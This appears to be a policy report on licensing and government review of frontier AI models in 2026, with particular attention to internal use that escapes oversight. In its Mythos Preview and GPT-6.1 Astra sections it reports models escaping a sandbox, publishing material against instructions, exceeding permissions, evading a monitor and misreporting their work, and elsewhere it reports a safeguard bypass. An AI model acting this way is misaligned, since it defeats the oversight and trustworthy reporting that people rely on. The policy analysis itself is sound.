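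## Approval tied to public release: China's rules and a United States Senate bill

Requiring approval at release gives the regulator a finished model to test, unlike a license tied to training compute. China's rules for generative AI require approval at release. A bill in the United States Senate would also apply its only prohibition at release, but would let the government demand access to models much earlier.

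### China's register of public services

The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023, effective that August. The Measures apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio, video or similar content. Article 2 exempts organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. The agencies added this exemption after consulting on a draft that lacked it. A company could therefore train the country's most capable model and have its whole staff use it without filing anything under the Measures.

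The approval step is in Article 17, which requires providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. In practice, officials examine a large model before the public can use it, and a provider that hasn't registered can't safely launch. The written rule looks more like notification than licensing, because the older algorithm rules it relies on allow ten working days after launch for the filing. The Cyberspace Administration had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025, up from 302 three months earlier, and the total has kept growing.

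The examination focuses on content. TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, requires providers to sample at least 1,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of them. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate sample of questions that it ought to refuse. A model could pass both tests and still be very good at helping engineers build its successor.

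The Measures apply less clearly to a company that runs a public chatbot and keeps a stronger model for itself. As a provider, the company has to explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors, so officials already know it well. But the stronger model isn't a service to the public, so the Measures don't seem to cover it. The penalties support this reading, since the authorities can order a provider to suspend its service but the text doesn't provide for an order to stop internal use. Chinese officials have other ways to put pressure on a domestic company, so developers may have less freedom than the text implies.

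China's later rules don't require approval for internal use either. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content, and amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commit the state to monitoring AI risks.

### What the Senate bill forbids and what it demands

Two years after proposing their licensing framework, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would require the Energy Department to set up a testing program within 90 days and, within 360 days, to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that includes recommendations on licensing. The bill itself would not create a licensing requirement.

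The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines "deploy" as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system "outside the custody of the developer", which excludes internal use. Nobody could deploy a covered system without participating in the testing program and giving the department, on request, whatever it needs for that program, which could include the code, the training data and the model's weights.

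These duties start much earlier than the ban. They apply to anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies a covered system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, even a company that has only taken steps to begin a training run. Kwon and Casper think a model built purely to automate a company's own research would arguably fall within this definition, though the phrase about commerce leaves room for dispute.

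The bill also makes release depend on the developer's cooperation and doesn't require a good test result. The department would test systems, including with experts who try to break their safeguards, and give each developer a formal report on the risks. But a developer that had met both duties could lawfully release a model that the department's testers considered dangerous.

### Knowing whom to ask

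The bill is Kwon and Casper's clearest example of the circular problem they found in AI rules. The department could obtain a model's weights only if it knew the company had a covered model. They argue that a company could break the law for years by failing to participate, and that the department might learn of it only from a whistleblower or when the company released something.

The claim that the bill cannot enforce its rules on systems that stay inside a company goes too far. The fine of at least $1 million a day applies to a developer that fails to participate as well as to one that deploys unlawfully, so a year's violation would cost at least $365 million even if the model never left the company. The argument about detection is stronger, because a fine deters little if nobody can discover the offense.

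The department could identify the companies that train covered systems more easily than it could find a system that a company left undisclosed. Few companies can afford a run of 10^26 operations, and most of them are well known. The bill lets the department request any "materials and information necessary to carry out the program", so it could ask each company for a list of its covered systems. The department could not tell from the list whether it was complete, and the company wouldn't have to include models trained with less computation.

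The ban's wording gives the department some further leverage. It prohibits deployment unless "that person", meaning the developer, complies with the duties. Read literally, it would bar a company that hid one covered model from releasing any other. But like any ban on release, it works only on a company with products to sell.

The broad duty to participate therefore partly resolves the circularity, but the bill doesn't require developers to report specific facts unprompted. Such a clause could be short, like the EU's requirement to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing its compute threshold.

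Measured against the four tests, the two designs differ most on coverage:

| Test | China's Interim Measures | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage before internal use | None | Yes, from the first steps toward a large training run |
| Visibility | Public services and the companies behind them | Potentially down to the weights, but only on request |
| Timing | Review before launch, none before internal use | No deadline for tests, and release need not wait for results |
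| Power to stop internal use | None; officials can suspend the public service | None; daily fines for failing to cooperate |

Under the Senate bill, the department could discover that an internal model was dangerous but would have little power to respond. It could recommend ways to contain the model and give Congress options for controlling superintelligence, which the bill says may include nationalization. It could not order the company to stop using the model.

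In June 2026, Legisletter's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), still listed the bill's latest action as its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill's provisions could return in a larger package, because a draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office includes a title with the same three headings.

### When the evaluator misses its deadline

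On June 2, 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law that would make release reviews mandatory but give the government no power to refuse a release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, went through OpenAI's blueprint for the law line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Her comments do not cover the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft bill that two House members published two days after the blueprint.

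Under the blueprint, the most capable models would need an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before public release, once the center had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI ran out of time, even because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

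Khan objects that this rule would bind developers least when the evaluator was busiest. She accepts that there is a legitimate reason not to put a single government censor between a company and its customers. She thinks disclosure and liability would work for most risks but are a poor answer to a catastrophe, which a lawsuit can't undo. She suggests either funding CAISI to keep up or giving it a limited extension when it misses a deadline.

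De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, takes the opposite position on deadlines. She wants the federal government's voluntary review of new models to have a maximum length, after which a model is released unless officials invoke a defined legal authority and state their reasons. She is concerned that an open-ended review gives officials unlimited discretion. A law could bring the two positions closer by allowing one extension, fixing its length and requiring written reasons for it.

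The choice matters much less for a model already in use inside the company, because the company keeps the model either way. OpenAI partly recognizes this in its blueprint, which says that evaluations triggered by deployment may not show governments enough about how capabilities evolve. It proposes periodic outside assessments that would also cover "highly capable internal deployments". Khan points out that these assessments would depend on measures of recursive self-improvement that nobody has yet agreed on, and that CAISI would have to develop those measures with the companies being assessed.

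### The House drafts of 2026

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act began as a 269-page discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have made large developers publish safety plans, hire licensed auditors every six months and disclose their risk assessments before releasing a new model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that CAISI would have received $100 million a year and a permanent place in law, but that its guidelines would have remained voluntary.

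The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. Its safety provisions became the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced on July 23, which deals with internal use far more directly than the Senate bill. It would require a large developer to register with the Commerce Department before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model, but it would set no approval step before internal use or release. The registration would count as a license under American administrative law, although the developer would have to provide information only about the company, its owners and its contacts, not its models. Operating without registration would cost $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, a small sum for a company that must have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years to count as large.

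Other duties would give the department more useful information. Large developers would normally send it a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. Very large ones, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also have to retain a licensed outside assessor with access to their staff, records and systems. The assessor would report at least every six months, and also within seven days of concluding that new capabilities had made an earlier favorable finding invalid. The seven-day requirement suits changing models better than a fixed schedule does, provided the assessor notices the change.

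A company counts as a large developer only if it has both the spending and revenue above $50 million over three years. One that spent billions of dollars on a powerful model but sold almost nothing would therefore escape registration, the quarterly summaries and the outside assessor. A release rule would miss the same company. The company would still have to report serious safety incidents under the bill if it had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Commerce could raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it, so the law couldn't easily adjust as developers learned to build equally capable models with less computation.

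The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a developer from using a model internally. On finding an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend or restrict the developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of the model, and the order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and willful ones would be crimes. The assessor would have 72 hours to refer an imminent risk to the Secretary.

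The standard for using this emergency power is high. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The incident would have to involve help with a weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or other serious crime, or a model that evades control. Evidence that an internal model had doubled the speed of AI research probably wouldn't be enough on its own. The emergency power would also be the only way for any federal body to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

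Congress hasn't agreed on who should review the models. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and considers private audits insufficient. The newsletter's own concern is that a few licensed assessors could become a bottleneck for new companies.

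Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills carrying most of the original package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing in the Energy and Commerce Committee. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that ten representatives, including both sponsors, urged House leaders in September to take up AI legislation immediately, but the House was about to leave for a recess lasting through the midterm elections. Obernolte hopes for a hearing in November and thinks a combined bill could be ready for a floor vote in December. Even if that bill became law in December, companies would not have to register until the end of 2027.

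## United States government review of new models in 2026

While these bills were pending in Congress, the Trump administration began deciding, without any licensing law, who could use new frontier models. In the summer of 2026 it set up a voluntary review, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to two models, and asked OpenAI to hold back a public launch. Officials were worried mainly about hacking. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected partners.

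### The executive order of June 2

President Trump nearly signed a stricter order in May. According to The Next Web, the draft would have required a 90-day review before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. He called off the signing on May 21 because he thought the order could weaken America's lead in AI. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which he signed on June 2, made the review voluntary and cut it to at most 30 days.

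The order told several agencies to design a framework that starts with the developer, who can ask whether a model still "under development" counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides with the help of a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. These might be banks or power companies that need time to fix their software before attackers have similar tools.

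The words "under development" allow a developer to submit a model for review long before launch, but don't require it to. The 30 days are counted back from a limited release, which is earlier than the point at which most release rules apply. But a company that intends to keep a model for itself has no release date to count from, so it could spend a year using a covered model to build the next one without the 30-day period ever starting. Because the benchmark tests only cyber skills, a model that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at hacking might not count as covered.

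The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the plan might help agencies detect vulnerabilities and possible abuse earlier. It also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if reviewers have too little time.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing a model. This statement applies only to that section, and another section preserves the powers that agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

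### The export-control letter

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They shared the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had already spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

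The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that officials tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. One official said the model had to remain locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

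On the evening of June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring the company to get a license before exporting either model to any country or giving it to any "foreign person", according to a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times (2026). Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

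This was a real license requirement, and its terms did not restrict American users. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for every customer. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government knew this would happen and used export law to block the models for everyone.

Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The company had an obvious interest in these results, although it added that testers at CAISI considered both the old and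 new safeguards extremely strong.

### What changed inside Anthropic

Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The letter therefore barred Anthropic's foreign-national employees from the two models, even in the company's offices. None of the administration's other steps that summer directly restricted a developer's use of its own model.

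But the restriction depended on a person's nationality, not the kind of work they did. Citizens and permanent residents could lawfully keep using the models for anything, including AI research. When rumors spread that the researcher Andrej Karpathy had lost access at Anthropic, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* pointed out that he was exempt because he holds a green card. A developer whose staff were all citizens or green-card holders could have kept both models in full internal use.

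Anthropic didn't disclose how many employees the ban affected. It announced that it was removing access for "all users" but didn't say whether this included its American staff. Some people probably continued to work with Fable, because Anthropic developed the new safeguards during the suspension and CAISI tested them.

The ban on employees ended in two stages. On June 26, Lutnick exempted selected partners, and the foreign-national employees of those partners and of Anthropic, from the license requirement for Mythos 5, but his letter did not address Fable 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Both products run on the same underlying model, so Anthropic's foreign researchers could lawfully work with that model again after 14 days by using Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards.

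Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable to customers on July 1, which is why sources disagree about the length of the suspension. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) counts 18 days, the duration of the controls. De Mooy counts 19, which fits the time until customers had Fable back.

There is no sign that training stopped. The letter named two models, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. It mentioned no halt to training in either statement, and it finished training three more models between July and October. The ban may have kept some foreign researchers from fine-tuning the two named models, but on a plain reading, the letter did not cover a successor under another name.

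The settlement included commitments about future models. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic promised designated agencies expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing. But the promise covers only testing before "broad release", so it too leaves out a model that stays inside the company. Lutnick also warned that the controls could return if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Noqta (2026).

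### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. At the government's request, it instead launched a preview for a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Sam Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information, cited in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). The administration agreed to a broad launch on July 8, 12 days after the preview began.

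De Mooy says roughly 100 organizations were approved and notes that nobody has published the criteria for choosing them. Two people told CNBC that by mid-July the administration was also taking over companies' choice of who would get early access to future models (CNBC, in ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

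The denial is right in a narrow sense, since no law required OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI had just seen what happened after Anthropic turned down a similar request. The preview limited only OpenAI's customers, and OpenAI's account of the request mentions no restriction on how its own employees used GPT-5.6.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. By September, groups from the left and right were calling for its publication. Stan (2026) adds in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of its industry preview. Large companies could plan for rules that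 many smaller rivals had to guess at.

The framework was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to the UK's AI Security Institute, which has tested several American models before their release.

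De Mooy thinks officials could keep the tests classified and still publish the threshold that triggers a review. For decades, export rules for encryption have stated the key length at which controls apply, while the government has kept its assessment methods secret. She wants a developer to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review the model. She also proposes written reasons for each decision and a right to appeal to another authority. A published threshold would be useful for internal models too, because a later law could impose a duty once a model crosses it, without waiting for a release date.

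### The argument over de facto licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), by Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case against the arrangement. Conner argues that the administration now sets the standards for new models, picks their first users and decides when the public can have them, all without authority from Congress. It could secretly give one political party early access before an election and refuse the other. It could also hold back a company's model to help a competitor. The administration's dispute with Anthropic makes this fear more concrete, since the Defense Department has been fighting in court to label the company a supply-chain risk.

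Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, called the June directive the "worst version" of a licensing regime. The government acted after the release, based on one report, with no agreed threshold for what makes a model too dangerous. But Transformer thinks companies shouldn't decide alone which risks society must bear. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic supports a statutory power to block unsafe deployments. The critics object mainly to how the government used its power, rather than to the power itself.

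The security case for some kind of review is fairly strong. A model that finds software flaws can help both attackers and defenders, and defenders need time to repair their systems before everyone has the model. De Mooy, a critic of the framework, calls review before release reasonable in principle because governments have long reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses. An official who must wait for a new law may be unable to act in time. Anthropic responded that a narrow bypass is too low a bar. It believes no developer can make a model completely resistant to bypasses, so the same standard would stop almost every new release.

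This debate has been almost entirely about release, and the risk that a company might use a model to build a much stronger one has played little part in it. Officials feared that hackers or foreign spies would get access to the models, and keeping a model inside the company largely prevents that unless someone steals it. A presidential memorandum of June 5 partly addressed theft by directing national security agencies to work with industry on data center security.

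### A voluntary accord, and what followed

On September 29, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies promised internal controls to monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical threats and to prevent hacking, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring. These controls apply during training as well as deployment, so the accord as written covers an earlier stage than the 30-day review.

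But the companies enforce the accord themselves. Each would have an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor to check them independently, and a board committee to review the audits and see that managers fix any problems. The government makes no decision at any of these steps. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding".

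The parties added dates to the accord at a meeting on December 3. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire the auditor and form the internal team by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They also set January 31 as a target for the first board reviews. Days before the meeting, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for more than the accord provides, calling for mandatory outside testing and for risk assessments that cover models used internally, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

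Amodei is unlikely to get mandatory rules from the current administration soon. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that on October 4, Trump chose Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. The group had 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Under its charter, it is to review how the government learns about hacks and other AI incidents and identify ways to strengthen the government's response "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. Clayton had already rejected a pause in development and argued that consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence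 Force'*, but those laws mostly apply after someone has been hurt.

The government's capacity to test models also looks weak. CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, had no permanent director in November and had stopped publishing its assessments, according to HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a secondhand summary of a news report. The summary puts the center's annual budget at $10 million, a tenth of what the House draft would have provided.

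The courts seem unlikely to settle the legal questions soon. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on June 23, arguing that letting someone use a model over the internet is not an export. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide.

### The four tests

| Step | Coverage before internal use | Visibility | Timing | Power to stop internal use |
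|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order and framework | None; developers may volunteer a model | Models that developers submit | Up to 30 days before a limited release | None |
| Export-control letter | None; it came three days after release | Commerce must already know of the model | Immediate | Over foreign nationals only |
| GPT-5.6 preview | None | Whatever OpenAI chose to share | 12 days from preview to approval | None |
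| White House accord | A promise of controls during training | Audits go to the company's board | First deadlines at the end of 2026 | Left to the company |

The administration does best on timing. It acted within days, partly because it had no published procedure to follow, but it did not act until a model had reached launch.

Export law may give the government a firmer basis for acting inside a developer than for cutting off customers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology, which Commerce has traditionally taken to mean handing over something like source code. A customer who prompts a model sees its answers but not its weights. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by collecting enough answers, but according to the essay, this is hard to reconcile with the department's own rules.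 An employee who works directly with the weights, by contrast, has access to the technology itself.

Anthropic might also have been able to invoke an exemption for software that is already widely available. A developer could hardly claim this exemption for a model it had never released, so Commerce might be able to send a similar letter about a purely internal model. Commerce would first have to learn that the model existed, and the letter would not stop American citizens and green-card holders at the company from using it.

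## Claude Mythos Preview and the option of not releasing a model

In early 2026, Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic then said it had no plan to release the model to the public, citing safety reasons, but another developer could withhold a model to avoid needing a license to release it.

### From internal use to a public model

Early signs during training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. According to the model's system card (a report on its tests), Anthropic made an early version widely available to its staff on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review. Anthropic kept adjusting the training afterward, so staff used several versions.

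The limited release came on April 7 as part of a program to defend important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organizations with access. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations on June 2, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

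Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first model of this class available to the public, on June 9 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). As late as June 2, Anthropic wrote that it had not built the safeguards a general release would need and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either.

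| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic opens an early version to its staff | 0 |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces the limited release | 42 |
| June 2 | Anthropic adds about 150 organizations | 98 |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public | 105 |

The 105 days are the time between the staff's first use of a Mythos-class model and the public's, but the two groups used different models. Anthropic's June system card describes Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 as versions of a new model, which was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview.

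A license required for public release would never have applied to Mythos Preview, but one required for limited release would have applied before partners got the model. If "several weeks" means three, partners got it around March 17. A 30-day review before that date would have had to begin around February 15, so a regulator could have seen the model, at least in an unfinished version, before staff had general access.

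### What Anthropic checked before internal use

Anthropic had let employees start using earlier models as soon as tests during training suggested that a version was ready. For Mythos Preview, it added a day of testing before employees could use the model in tools that let it act on its own, such as Claude Code. Only a small group had access that day. Specialists in alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend), security and the inner workings of models ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel.

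Testers gave Claude Mythos Preview a week's worth of real prompts from the company's internal coding agents and checked whether it was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous capabilities. They also tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys, and it refused even under pressure. They found no sign of consistent harmful goals. But the model was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes reported made-up steps as work it had done. Research leaders reviewed the findings and allowed internal use.

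The most worrying behavior appeared only after that. In one test, a researcher's simulated user told an early version to break out of a secured computer and send a message. It did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Another early version published internal technical material on a public page against an employee's wishes. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, it also shut down everyone else's similar jobs. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions, and believed the model had been trying to complete its tasks by unacceptable means rather than pursuing a hidden goal.

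Anthropic admitted that it had not known how much risk these versions posed when it first gave them to its staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls the one-day review an important and overlooked detail, and points out that the most concerning behaviors emerged only in later internal use. Anthropic offers several explanations. The worst failures are rare, so testers need many examples to find them. They also tend to occur in long working sessions, which automated tests imitate poorly, and a small group of testers can't reproduce the variety of a whole company's work.

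A regulator would face these problems too. A one-day check before internal use can rule out the most obvious dangers, but some failures may show up only once hundreds of people are using the model. A license for internal use would therefore need to include monitoring afterward and a way to withdraw permission.

### What the staff used the model for

Anthropic soon used Mythos Preview for ordinary company work. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) lists heavy use for coding and generating data, and mentions research and development, model training, security and the safeguards on released models. People checked in often during some of this work, but not all of it. The model could not manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions that worried Anthropic, such as tampering with safety research or with later models' training data.

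Anthropic concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview could not yet dramatically accelerate AI research. The model had improved more than the earlier trend predicted, but the company attributed this to causes other than AI doing the research. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it.

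Anthropic chose what to tell outsiders about the model and when. It gave the model to outside testers, including government organizations, and told Platformer, for *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, that it had briefed senior US officials before the April announcement. It published the system card on the day of the announcement, six weeks after internal use began.

### Why Anthropic held the model back

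Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview largely because of its hacking ability. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, often without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi compared the decision with OpenAI's delay of GPT-2, an early language model, and argued that OpenAI had acted as a general precaution while Anthropic faced a specific danger.

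No law required Anthropic to hold the model back. The company's own safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, didn't require it either, according to a footnote in the system card. The government did have some influence later in the spring, when, according to Zvi's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the White House refused to let Anthropic add more partners.

Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* objects that the public had to rely on one company's goodwill. It proposes licensing very large training runs and letting regulators pause a deployment when a model crosses a set threshold. Regulators could use the pause power only once a developer wanted to make a model broadly available, a limit meant to keep them from interfering with training and testing. Anthropic didn't want to make Mythos Preview broadly available, so the power would not have applied to the model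 that prompted the proposal.

A legislature could more easily adapt a proposal from ARI, an advocacy group, for independent oversight before deployment. The oversight would be based partly on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. ARI is mainly concerned with models that reach outsiders. But if a law listed the developer's own research as a use that requires a safety case, the company would have to make that case before its staff used the model for research.

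### Other models that stayed inside

Safe Superintelligence, a company that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, plans not to release any product until it has built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If it keeps to this plan, a release license won't apply until the superintelligence already exists. With no sales, the company would also be exempt from most of the FRONTIER Act's duties.

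OpenAI has published mathematical results from a model it hasn't released. Outsiders can check the proofs but can't examine the system that produced them. Publishing a proof would not count as deployment under the Senate bill. A developer could likewise share or sell a model's discoveries without needing permission to release the model.

GPT-6.1 Astra differs because OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026. The company shelved the release in September after the model failed to meet its safety standards, according to *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026). In some tests, the model misreported what it had done or exceeded its permissions, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training.

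Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. That is sensible for a product, but it also means that a model can fail the release test and still meet the company's own standards for some internal use.

### Whether the need for revenue forces a release

Training frontier models is expensive, and most developers need customers to pay for it. This might limit how long a company can keep its best model to itself. Anthropic still did not release Mythos Preview, and *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (Wiblin, 2026) put the lost revenue in the billions.

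But a developer that withholds its best model can still sell an older or weaker one, so it loses only the difference:

Cost of withholding = revenue from selling the best model − revenue from selling the next best

Suppose, for illustration, that a company's best model would bring in $12 billion a year and its older one brings in $9 billion. Keeping the best model inside for four months would cost the company $1 billion, because it would bring in $3 billion instead of $4 billion. The company would accept that loss if it valued the gains more highly. Those might include avoiding a review and the risk of refusal, keeping its methods from rivals, and having more chips free for research.

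Anthropic's sales in the spring of 2026 followed this pattern, although its reasons were different. It had released Claude Opus 4.8 to the public by June 2, while the stronger Mythos Preview remained restricted. It also planned to charge Glasswing partners for using Mythos Preview once their free credits ran out, at $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. A developer can also earn money indirectly from a withheld model by using it to write code or generate training data for a weaker model that it sells.

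Competition makes withholding a model more expensive. If a rival releases something better, sales of the developer's older model might fall to $4 billion a year, and withholding the new one for the same four months would cost about $2.7 billion. The developer then has a strong reason to release something, but it only needs to keep up with its rivals. If its internal model is far ahead of theirs, it can release a weaker one and keep the best one internal. The company with the largest lead, whose internal models a regulator would most want to see, is therefore under the least financial pressure to release them. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to need six to twelve months to match Mythos Preview.

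A stricter release license gives a developer more reason to keep a model internal, unless the law also covers internal use. A voluntary 30-day review is a small burden, so few developers would give up billions of dollars to avoid it. A mandatory license that took a year, and that the regulator might refuse, would be a much stronger reason not to release.

### What would show that a developer was avoiding the rules

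A company that withheld a model to avoid a license would probably give safety as its reason, so its public explanation wouldn't be enough to establish its motive. Internal documents would be the best evidence, particularly if managers had compared the cost of a review with the value of using the model privately. Such documents would most likely come out through whistleblowers or court cases.

A company's conduct could also reveal that it was withholding a model to avoid licensing rules. One sign would be a developer selling the model only where no license was needed. Another would be a group of companies starting to hold back their best models just after a licensing law took effect, with no change in test results to explain it. A regulator might also look at whether the developer was preparing for a release. A company with a real safety concern would be likely to spend money on fixing the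 problem and to restrict risky internal use, while a company avoiding the rules would have less reason to do either.

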